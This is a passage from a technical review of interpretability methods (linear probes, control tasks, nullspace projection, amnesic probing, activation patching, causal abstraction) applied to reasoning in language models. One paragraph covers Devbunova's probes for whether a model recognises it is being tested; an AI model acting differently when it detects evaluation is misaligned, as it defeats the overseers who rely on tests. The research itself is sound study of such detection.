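Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, developed a control better suited to multi-step tasks. They trained a transformer on small programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text gave the commands and the first and last positions, but never the positions in between. They probed for these missing positions, first with the true ones as labels and then with labels calculated as if the commands had different meanings. A probe that only read the commands and computed the positions itself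 should do equally well on both, if the altered version is no harder to learn. If the probe does better on the true positions, the difference must then come from the network's training, and Jin and Rinard report evidence of this kind.

A similar control for B would be a label that is true when A and "If B then C" are both present. A probe can compute this label from recorded premises just as easily, but the label has no logical meaning. If both labels are equally decodable, the score for B is not evidence that the network deduced B. It is not evidence against a deduction either, since a network could derive B and also keep a record of the premises.

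### A perfect score for three kinds of reasoning

None of these controls helps if the labels go together with something else in the data. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, examined this problem in research on types of reasoning. In *deduction* the conclusion must follow from the premises, *induction* generalises from examples, and *abduction* looks for the best explanation. The team took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks:

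| Benchmark | Label | Content | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deduction | Logic questions about a passage | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Induction | School science questions | 4 |
| αNLI | Abduction | Choosing what best explains two observations | 2 |

Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, answered 86% of the 750 questions correctly with its thinking mode switched off. The researchers then trained linear probes on the model's hidden state at the last token of each question. At layer 32, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions.

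Sahoo and colleagues argue that this perfect score reflects the format of the questions. A probe trained to name the benchmark also scored 100%, but this is not further evidence, because the two sets of labels are the same except for their names. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect without the two-option questions, so the number of options cannot be the only cue. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. That figure looks wrong, because the number of options is enough to identify every αNLI question and guess half of the others correctly, which gives an accuracy of two thirds.

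Their main test removed the format from the hidden states. They used a regression to predict each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The team ran two further tests of the model's behaviour. They compared each written solution with short descriptions of the three types of reasoning, and the closest description matched the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time. They regard this as close to chance and conclude that the model reasons in much the same way on all three. But with several hundred solutions, luck alone would rarely produce more than about 37%, so the agreement is probably real, though weak. The subject matter of the benchmarks could explain it.

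The other test was an intervention, known as *steering*. While the model answered questions it had previously got wrong, the researchers pushed its layer-32 hidden states from the average for one type of reasoning towards the average for another. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for pushes of the same size in 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives

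$$p = \frac{5+1}{20+1} \approx 0.286$$

This is far from significant, but the test was very small. It used at most 15 questions, so the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is at most about one question. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result could have been significant at the 5% level only if every random direction had done worse. Also, switching to another type of reasoning might not correct an answer.

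### Why the drop to chance was inevitable

Every LogiQA question has the label "deduction", and no other question does. The same holds for the other two pairs, so removing the benchmark's identity also removes the type of reasoning. If we leave aside the other two features and a small penalty in the regression, the subtraction amounts to

$$r_i = h_i - \bar h_{b(i)}$$

where $\bar h_{b(i)}$ is the average hidden state for the benchmark that question $i$ comes from. Afterwards, all three groups have the same average. A linear probe needs a difference between averages, and without one, logistic regression does best by ignoring the hidden state.

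Suppose one number in Qwen3-14B's hidden state were 1 during deduction and 0 otherwise. This would be ideal evidence that the model represents deduction separately. But the number would be 1 for every LogiQA question, so subtracting the LogiQA average would leave 0. For the other benchmarks, the number would be 0 before and after the subtraction. The subtraction would therefore remove the evidence, and the test would yield chance accuracy.

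Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove genuine signal, and they suggest that future work remove only the number of options and the response length. Yet they conclude that the separation comes "entirely" from format, which their data do not support. The design cannot distinguish the effect of format from that of reasoning type, so neither the 100% score nor the 33.5% score is evidence of whether the model represents types of reasoning.

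A better argument appears elsewhere in the paper. Some ARC questions probably do not require induction, so a probe that detected the type of reasoning should disagree with the label on those questions. This probe never disagreed, which is what we would expect if it detected the benchmark instead. Format or subject matter is therefore the more likely explanation for the perfect score, although the model could still represent the type of reasoning as well.

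Researchers who decode brain scans have the same problem. *Confounds in neuroimaging* discusses matching as a solution. For example, to predict people's strength from brain scans without detecting their sex instead, researchers can train only on pairs of men and women who are equally strong. If few such pairs exist, they lose much of their data. In the Qwen3-14B study, no two questions from different benchmarks have the same label, so matching would leave no data.

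### The same words with a different logical structure

A better design varies the format and the property separately. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. Devbunova trained one this way on Llama-3.1-8B, then rewrote chat messages as benchmark-style questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the conversational test items.

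Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, and it mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. This shows that varied training data can stop a probe from relying on format. However, all the non-test prompts, in both formats, came from a single collection of chats. The probe may have learned to recognise that collection, so the result does not establish Devbunova's conclusion that it detects testing.

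For types of reasoning, both labels should therefore come from the same material. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, created matched problems by exchanging a premise and the conclusion of the same argument. A probing study could extend this idea to sets of four:

| Rule | Fact | Reasoning required |
|---|---|---|
| All balls in the bag are white. | This ball is in the bag. | Deduction: it is white. |
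| All balls in the bag are white. | This ball is white. | Abduction: it may be from the bag. |
| All white balls are in the bag. | This ball is white. | Deduction: it is in the bag. |
| All white balls are in the bag. | This ball is in the bag. | Abduction: it may be white. |

Every problem would end with the same question and offer the same number of options. Each rule and each fact would appear once with each label, so neither alone predicts the label. The label depends on how they combine, as in exclusive or, so a linear probe cannot compute it from a hidden state that records only which sentences are present. A random layer might combine them by accident, so the study would still need an untrained network for comparison.

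The probe could still use one cue, which is that the fact repeats the first half of the rule in deductions and the second half in abductions. Wording half of the rules as "A ball is white if it is in the bag" would remove this cue. Testing the probe on new words would show whether it had learned more than particular phrases about balls and bags. Abe and colleagues provide 27 sets of terms that could be used for this test.

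The content of the arguments also needs to vary independently of their logic. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that, in Qwen2.5-32B, the difference between valid and invalid arguments ran roughly parallel to the difference between true and false statements. A validity probe could therefore respond to believable content, unless the valid and invalid arguments are equally believable.

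Even in this design, the labels would describe the problem rather than how the model handles it. With eight worked examples, GPT-4 solved 95.8% of Abe and colleagues' deductive problems but only 28.7% of their abductive ones. A model that fails at abductive problems may be doing something other than abduction on them, so researchers would have to compare the probe's output with the model's answers.

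In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) wanted to use probes to find out whether a model had seen a benchmark in training, and required that nobody be able to tell the seen and unseen questions apart from their text alone. Tests of reasoning cannot meet this standard, because a careful reader can always recognise a deduction. But a classifier that only counts words should do no better than chance, and it would do no better on the four problems above. Building matched questions is also safer than correcting for differences afterwards. In one of Braun's tests, the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the calculation included the uncertainty of the correction.

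### What it means when a probe fails

Pimentel and colleagues argue that hidden states nearly always contain the information about a property, so a low probe score can only mean that the particular probe did not extract it from the hidden states tested with the examples used. Early studies often took a low score as a sign that the property was absent, and Belinkov quotes several examples.

In six of the eleven languages they tested, including Finnish and Turkish, the probes extracted less information about a word's part of speech from BERT's hidden states than from a fixed vector for that word, even though the hidden states in theory contain at least as much. The researchers trained 50 probes for each comparison and kept the best, so careless training is an unlikely cause. They attribute the shortfall to the limited number of examples.

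A linear probe will also miss a property that the network stores in a non-linear form. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find which word another word depends on in a sentence. Their simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and one with a hidden layer reached 92.3%, though the second could memorise more. A probe may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer or token, for example by looking for B at the premises in a model that works backward from the question.

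A failure to find an effect is more informative if the researcher knows how large an effect the test could have detected. In simulations, Braun's method had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one to two percentage points in probe accuracy between the input and the best layer. But it found nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the benchmark. Braun leaves open whether the training left no trace that a linear probe can detect or the method missed the trace on real text.

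When testing for deduction, researchers could first try the probe on a network that is known to derive the conclusion, such as the BERT that Zhang and colleagues programmed by hand. If the probe failed there, its failure on a trained network would mean very little. If it succeeded, a later failure would be some evidence that the trained network doesn't represent the conclusion, though it might still do so in another form.

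## Testing whether the network uses what a probe reads

Even a carefully controlled probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe reads. The probe is trained after the network, and the probe's score depends only on the hidden states, not on what later layers do with them. In the A-B-C example, a network might record B because B was useful for other questions in training, but answer this question from a stored table. A probe would read B perfectly even though B had no effect on the answer.

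It is unclear how often this happens. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which networks' predictions tended to follow the properties that had short description lengths. But Tamkin and colleagues found that features with high probe scores often differed from the features that mattered when a network was trained further. To find out whether a particular network uses what a probe reads, researchers have to intervene on it.

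### Deleting a probe's direction

The simplest intervention deletes the direction *w* that a linear probe has learned. With *w* scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h · w = 2 and h' = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum is now zero for this and every other input, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. The rest of the network then runs on h'. Researchers usually take a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the network needed the property, and no loss as evidence that it did not.

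Both conclusions assume that the property is gone. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which it isn't. A network stores a yes-or-no property y twice, so h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Deleting that direction leaves h' = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If later layers read the first number, the network's accuracy collapses even though y is still there. If they read the second, its accuracy stays the same even though it depends on y.

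The same thing can happen without an exact copy. In the earlier example of true and false statements, logistic regression found the direction (1, −1), and the difference of means pointed along (1, 0). Deleting one has a different effect from deleting the other:

| Statement | Hidden state | After deleting (1, −1) | After deleting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) |
| True | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) |
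| False | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| False | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) |

After the first deletion, which removes the direction that classifies better, a new linear probe still gets three of the four statements right, because the averages for true and false statements still differ. After the second, nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones.

### Deleting directions until linear probes fail

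*Iterative nullspace projection* repeats the deletion. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier and project the hidden states onto its *null space*, the directions that don't affect its output. They then train a new classifier on the projected states, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always choosing the most common label.

They first used the method to remove gender associations from word vectors. Before the removal, a linear classifier perfectly separated words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small network with a hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The method therefore erases a property only for linear probes.

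Every round also deletes whatever else lies along the same direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference of means hid gender about as well as the 35 rounds did. The single projection also disturbed the remaining information less, so words kept more of their nearest neighbours. This fits the table above, in which one deletion along the difference of means was enough.

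### What BERT loses when a property is gone

In *amnesic probing*, researchers erase a property from a network's hidden states and have the network continue from the edited states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, which predicts words. They erased six grammatical properties, one at a time, from the last layer's hidden states, which have 768 numbers each. As a control, they deleted as many random directions as they had deleted to erase the property. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, mainly because it could see them in the input.

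| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label), % | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy after erasure, % | After random deletion, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Types of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
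| Ends of phrases | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes read phrase boundaries well, yet erasing them did no harm. Parts of speech were also easy to read, and erasing them did far more damage than random deletion. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance. But with only six properties, they could not have detected a correlation unless it was almost perfect. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that probes can read properties the network doesn't need.

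The effect was small when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% when they erased the starts of phrases and to 56.2% when they erased the ends, slightly more than with random deletion. In the same setting, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers, so BERT seems to use them, but before the last layer.

The result for grammatical relations is weak for another reason. The procedure deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much harm. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs these relations, but only about five percentage points of the drop in accuracy are specific to them.

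They also gave BERT the erased labels back as extra numbers and retrained its output step. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, which suggests that the missing labels had caused the damage. For grammatical relations it rose only to 73.8%, so the erasure had removed other information too.

As expected, erasing part-of-speech information led BERT to replace "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after.

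### Refitting the probe

Jiang tested on a larger scale whether deleting one direction removes a property. The experiments used small networks with four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. Besides a transformer, they included two standard recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU, and two newer ones, Mamba and Mamba-2, which also update a running state as they read. Each network learned one of three tasks, and had to give an answer after every symbol:

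- *Parity*: is the number of 1s so far odd or even?
- *Permutation*: which of six possible orders are three objects in, after a series of swaps and rotations?
- *Bracket depth*: how many brackets are still open?

Four training runs for each combination gave 60 networks. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly fitted probe came within 0.02 of the original score in 58 of them. The score stayed at 1.000 for the bracket transformer's first layer and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for a parity Mamba's last layer. The score still recovered with new probes when Jiang deleted every direction the original probe had used.

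The same deletion left the property in place, yet it lowered the networks' accuracy by close to a third on bracket depth and by between 0% and 4.9% on parity and permutation. These results therefore don't show that the networks needed the property for bracket depth or that they didn't need it for the other two tasks, though they would usually be read that way.

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection with a limit of 100 directions, and measured the damage as

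$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

A drop of 1 means that the network is reduced to guessing. The averages for parity, where chance is 0.5, were:

| Network | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Relative drop | Drop after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Mamba | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
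| Mamba-2 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| GRU | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The results for permutation were similar, with drops of 0.85 to 0.98. So most of the networks that had seemed unaffected by erasing one direction failed almost completely when many were erased. Jiang concludes that the networks do depend on what the probes read.

The evidence for this conclusion is much clearer for Mamba-2 than for the LSTM. After the erasure, the accuracy of linear probes on Mamba-2 fell almost to chance. A new probe still read parity from the LSTM with 86% accuracy, so by Jiang's own argument the LSTM's drop does not show that it depended on parity.

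But the property under test was the answer itself, and for parity Jiang erased it from the last layer in every network except some of the GRUs. Little more than the output step follows that layer. If no linear probe can find the answer there, a linear output step is unlikely to find it either, so a complete erasure was almost certain to harm performance. In the A-B-C example, this would be like erasing C just before the network answers, from which we could learn nothing about B.

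One Mamba trained on parity was an exception. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514, but the network still solved the task. Its answer depends entirely on the last layer, so parity must have survived there in a form that linear probes don't detect.

Bracket depth is a more informative case because Jiang erased it from the transformer's first layer, which is followed by three more. Deleting 32 directions reduced relative accuracy by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. The erasure was incomplete, since after 100 deletions new probes still read the depth correctly 31% of the time, compared with about 9% for guessing.

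Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models after training them further on the tasks. On parity, Pythia-160M lost 0.71 of its relative accuracy after erasure and Mamba-130M lost 0.89, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 0.03. These figures are also for partial erasure, since only 4 of 16 runs across both models and two tasks reached chance within the limit of 256 directions. On bracket depth, Pythia lost 0.42 from random deletion alone, because 256 directions are a third of its hidden state.

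### Adding a direction or copying a state

Researchers can also *add* a property and see whether the output follows. *Steering* changes a hidden state to

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

where *v* is a direction, such as a probe's weights or a difference of means, and α sets the strength of the push. Barez and colleagues credit Giulianelli and colleagues with first using a trained probe to steer a network, in 2018. Marks and Tegmark's experiments on truth, described earlier, worked this way, as did the inconclusive test on types of reasoning.

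If steering works, the network responds to the direction. But strong steering can produce a hidden state that no real input would produce, and it can change several features at once. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction which works for one task or kind of text may fail on another.

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state with one the network computed for another input, which avoids making arbitrary changes to the state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save a hidden state. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the corresponding hidden state with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that hidden state carries information that determines the answer.

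Patching can have a large effect even when deletion has almost none. In the pretrained Mamba, deleting a probe's direction barely affected parity. But when Jiang replaced the second-to-last layer's hidden state at one position with the state from another input, the scores moved 97.5% of the way to the other input's scores.

Copying a whole hidden state does not show *which* information in it mattered. To find out, researchers copy only the part along a direction *v* of length 1, from input A into input B:

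$$h_B' = h_B + (h_A\cdot v - h_B\cdot v)\,v$$

### When a patch opens an unused path

A patch of this kind can change the output in the expected way without touching the information that the network normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

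The output depends on x through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, although changing it could change the output.

Suppose researchers patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. The hidden state is (5, 0, 5) for x = 5 and (1, 0, 1) for x = 1, and the patch changes the second to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced x, but the third unit still holds 1. The output changed because the difference between the inputs in the first unit led the patch to switch on the second unit.

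Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model should continue "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that certain attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP between them contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to train a single direction in that MLP so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. DAS finds a direction or a larger part of a hidden state by training it to change the output as intended.

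They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model would on average have no preference.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden state | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% |
| For comparison: a direction trained on the layer's full hidden state | 140.7% |
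| That direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 127.5% |

Copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying only one direction of that state greatly weakened it. Most of this weakening depended on a component of the direction that the MLP's output ignores, as in the three-unit network. The direction in the full hidden state kept nearly all its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine.

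Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions are facts about the geometry of hidden states, and that the proposed test can rule out good explanations. For example, everyone accepts the direction of the third unit in the three-unit network as genuine, but by their calculation, removing the ignored part of that direction leaves only 20% of the effect.

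That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. An ordinary patch would rescale it to length 1, which would restore the whole effect. The same would happen for the misleading direction, because removing the ignored part turns both directions into multiples of (0, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot separate the two in this network, though their number makes the problem look larger than it is.

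They also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply in advance that several parts of a model often share the work, so three such shifts together could change the answer. Geiger later became a co-author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

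Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general check, which is to compare the part with the whole. If copying a hidden state changes it by Δ, the output changes by approximately g · Δ, where *g* is the output's gradient. Splitting Δ into two perpendicular parts gives

$$g\cdot\Delta = g\cdot\Delta_1 + g\cdot\Delta_2$$

Under this approximation, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other part moves the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2's MLP, the rest of the hidden state would have to contribute about −55%.

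Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. In one test on film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the last hidden state of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, which changed the answer exactly as much as replacing the review did. Copying only a trained direction within that state had three times the effect. Most of this kind of excess came from the training goal, since it disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input instead of making the new answer as likely as possible. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state does not catch every misleading patch. In the three-unit network, the two effects are exactly the same even though the direction is misleading.

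### Matching a whole algorithm

*Causal abstraction* tests whether a network follows an algorithm with several variables, rather than whether it uses a single property. Researchers write down the algorithm, assign each variable to part of a hidden state, and swap those parts between inputs. The network's answers should change the same way the algorithm's do when researchers swap the corresponding variables.

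In the A-B-C example, the algorithm is the deriving network's: first B, then C. Take two questions:

- The first has both rules but not A, so B is false and the answer is no.
- The second has A and "If A then B" but lacks "If B then C", so B is true but the answer is again no.

The experimenter then copies B from the second question into the first. The algorithm now answers yes, because B is true and the first question contains "If B then C". A network that stores B separately and uses it should also answer yes, although it answers no to both original questions. A yes here is much stronger evidence that the network uses B than a successful ordinary patch, which could work by copying the other question's answer.

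*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Wu and colleagues report about 85% for Alpaca, a language model, on a simple reasoning task, including on tests unlike the training examples. In GPT-2, they found 70% for name position in a layer's full hidden state and 4% in its MLP. A score of 100% would still cover only the swaps that researchers tried.

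The method depends on how freely researchers may match variables to hidden states. According to Barez and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm the researcher chooses.

The table network shows how this can happen. It has no state for B, but a mapping can label each of its eight hidden states "B true" or "B false". When the test switches B on in the first question, the mapping can translate the result into a hidden state for which the network answers yes. The network then passes the test even though the mapping did the deduction. An overpowerful probe creates the same problem without an intervention.

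One answer is to allow only simple mappings. DAS, for example, uses only rotations of the hidden state. This restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, which they may not. Even linear mappings may be too flexible. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that a linear mapping sometimes scores higher than the network does on its own task, and may therefore have learned the task itself.

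Testing on new cases also helps, because a mapping that had merely memorised eight hidden states would fail on new letters. Wu and colleagues had already argued for such tests in 2024, when they criticised an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A mapping that had learned the rule of deduction could still pass, but researchers can detect this by running the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, the mapping is performing the deduction, not the network.

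### Checks on an intervention

After deleting a property from the hidden states, researchers should fit a new probe to the changed states, which takes only one more round of training. They should also probe later layers, because the network may rebuild the property from other tokens or from non-linear traces. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

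A random control has to delete as many directions as the probe-based test, because results for different numbers of deletions are not comparable. In the bracket transformer, deleting 32 random directions lowered relative accuracy by 0.04, and deleting 100 lowered it by 0.59.

The effect of deleting a direction can also depend on how much the hidden states vary along it. Jiang compared probe directions with random ones along which the hidden states varied about equally. The damage from deleting one of these random directions never exceeded 0.004, so variation alone did not explain the damage from deleting probe directions. In the pretrained Mamba, however, hidden states varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along a random one, so the 0.02% loss from deleting it doesn't show whether the model needed parity.

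The result can also depend on the layer. Probes for bracket depth scored perfectly at more than one layer of small Mamba models, but deleting the probe's direction lowered performance by 12% to 14% at the third layer and had no effect at the fourth. In Pythia-160M, the probe scored highest at the last of twelve layers, but deletion did the most damage at the eighth.

Researchers also need to read and change the same hidden state, which is easy to get wrong when they compare different kinds of network. A Mamba layer returns its output separately from the running hidden state, and the true hidden state is the sum of the two. If researchers save only the running part, their saved state is one layer behind. Jiang measured a relative difference of 0.31 in the middle of the network and more than 0.90 at either end. In Pythia, the standard software rescales the last hidden state before saving it,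 whereas a deletion acts on the state before rescaling. A probe trained on the saved version would therefore read different numbers from the ones the deletion changes.

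## Probing for the intermediate steps of a deduction

When a prompt contains all the premises, researchers know which conclusions follow and can look for them inside the network. In the A-B-C example, the prompt contains A and both rules but not B. If a probe detects B and did not compute B itself, the network must have derived it. Most studies of this kind use artificial puzzles, because a program can calculate every intermediate step and the network cannot have stored the answers beforehand.

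### Reading a proof from attention weights

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a probe called MechanisticProbe. They describe a proof as a tree, with the starting statements at height 0 and each further step one level higher. They use the probe to try to recover this tree from the model's attention weights instead of its hidden states.

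They tested GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model from 2023. For each k, they trained a separate copy of GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. The tree for this task has the k smallest numbers at the bottom and the answer at the top. LLaMA-7B answered true-or-false questions from ProofWriter, a collection of puzzles made of facts and rules in English, and multiple-choice science questions from ARC.

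For an input of 100 tokens, LLaMA computes millions of attention weights, far too many for a simple probe. Hou and colleagues reduced them in several ways:

- They kept only the attention from the last token to the others, because the model produces its answer there.
- They averaged over all the heads in each layer. For GPT-2, this leaves 12 values for each number in the list, one per layer.
- For LLaMA, they also pooled the tokens of each statement and left out layers that the model could lose without doing worse on the task.

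The probe consists of two nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case according to the most similar known cases. One predicts whether a statement belongs to the proof. The other takes the statements that do belong and predicts their height. Hou and colleagues compare both with the same classifiers on a randomly initialised model:

$$S = \frac{F - F_{\mathrm{rand}}}{1 - F_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

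F is the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and $F_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is its F1 score on the random model. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the probing score is 0.8, or 80%. GPT-2 could not do the task at all before fine-tuning. The scores changed as follows:

| k | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Score for finding the k smallest numbers, before and after (%) | Score for height, before and after (%) |
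|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4 | 5.9, 93.7 | 20.7, 98.1 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 20.7, 88.3 | 8.0, 92.5 |
| 6 | 92.6 | 24.8, 86.9 | 11.2, 95.1 |
| 8 | 91.3 | 22.3, 78.7 | 1.1, 93.9 |

The probe could identify the k smallest numbers from the attention in the first few layers, but it could not reliably identify which of them was the answer until layer 10 of 12. This fits a procedure that first narrows the list to those k numbers and then selects the answer from them.

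Hou and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 needs this attention by removing attention heads. They measured how strongly each head focused on numbers of a particular rank, such as the third smallest, and on a particular position in the list. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the 10% of heads most focused on rank, but hardly changed when they removed the 40% most focused on position. GPT-2 therefore uses attention that depends on the size of the numbers. But any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to compare sizes, so this test doesn't show that the model works in two stages.

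The results for LLaMA are harder to interpret. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model correctly answered 95.1% of ProofWriter puzzles with four statements and 86.1% of those with 24. Over the same range, the score for finding the useful statements dropped from 44.8% to 9.4%. Either LLaMA found the right statements in a way that averaged attention doesn't show, or it often answered without them. The score for height stayed between 78% and 93%, but height was probably easier to predict. In a one-step proof, the statements at the bottom are facts and the one above them is a rule, so a classifier only has to tell rules from facts.

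Hou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.71 between LLaMA's accuracy on random groups of puzzles and the height score. Harder puzzles could lower both, so the correlation doesn't show that one depends on the other.

The main limit is that the trees are shallow. Hou and colleagues used only ProofWriter puzzles with trees of depth one at most, and the number task has depth one too. A one-step proof has no intermediate conclusion, since the answer B follows directly from A and "If A then B". Only some of the ARC questions reached depth two, where LLaMA answered 55.4% correctly and the height score was 53.4%. MechanisticProbe therefore shows that a model's choice of premises is decodable, and the head removals add evidence that GPT-2 uses that choice, but it doesn't show that either model derives intermediate conclusions.

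### Climbing a tree one level per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a task that requires several steps before the model writes its next token. The prompt lists the connections in a tree of 16 nodes in random order, then names the root and a goal at the end of one branch. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, so at each fork it has to work out which branch leads there.

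The researchers trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer on 150,000 trees. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Suppose the path is 7 → 3 → 9 → 12, and the model has to write the node after 7. It works backward from the goal:

1. Layer 1 copies the goal, 12, to the last token. It also copies the start of each connection to the token for its end, so the token for 12 in "9 → 12" now carries 9 as well.
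2. Layer 2 finds the connection that ends in 12 and copies 9 to the last token.
3. Layer 3 finds the connection that ends in 9 and copies 3 to the last token. Since 3 is directly below the root, it is the next node.

Linear probes confirmed that layer 1 stores each whole connection at its second token and the goal at the last token. The F1 score for reading the connection from that position rose from 0.11 before the layer to 1.00 after it, and the score for reading the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

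For the later layers, Brinkmann and colleagues used *causal scrubbing*, which swaps internal values that ought to be interchangeable if an explanation is correct. If layer 3 writes the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place, however much they differ otherwise. The measure of success is

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{scrubbed}} - L_{\mathrm{random}}}{L_{\mathrm{model}} - L_{\mathrm{random}}}$$

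where the three losses are those of the model after the swaps, of uniform guessing and of the unchanged model. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five connections, the most that the five layers after the first can climb.

On longer paths, the model starts additional climbs at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins the pieces at the end. A probe read these partial paths with an F1 score of about 0.93. When the researchers replaced the hidden states at those tokens with ones from other trees, predictions did not change on paths of up to four connections, but changed considerably on paths of more than five. The model also favours nodes below the current one that have further nodes below them, which is a good guess when the goal is still far away. Its 99.7% accuracy therefore comes from both step-by-step search and this rule of thumb.

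This is good evidence that a network carries out a rule step by step on new cases, the strongest of the four claims, for paths of up to five connections. The test used new trees but reused node names from training. The detailed analysis covered only prompts that list the connections from the bottom of the tree upward.

### The same kind of search in pretrained models

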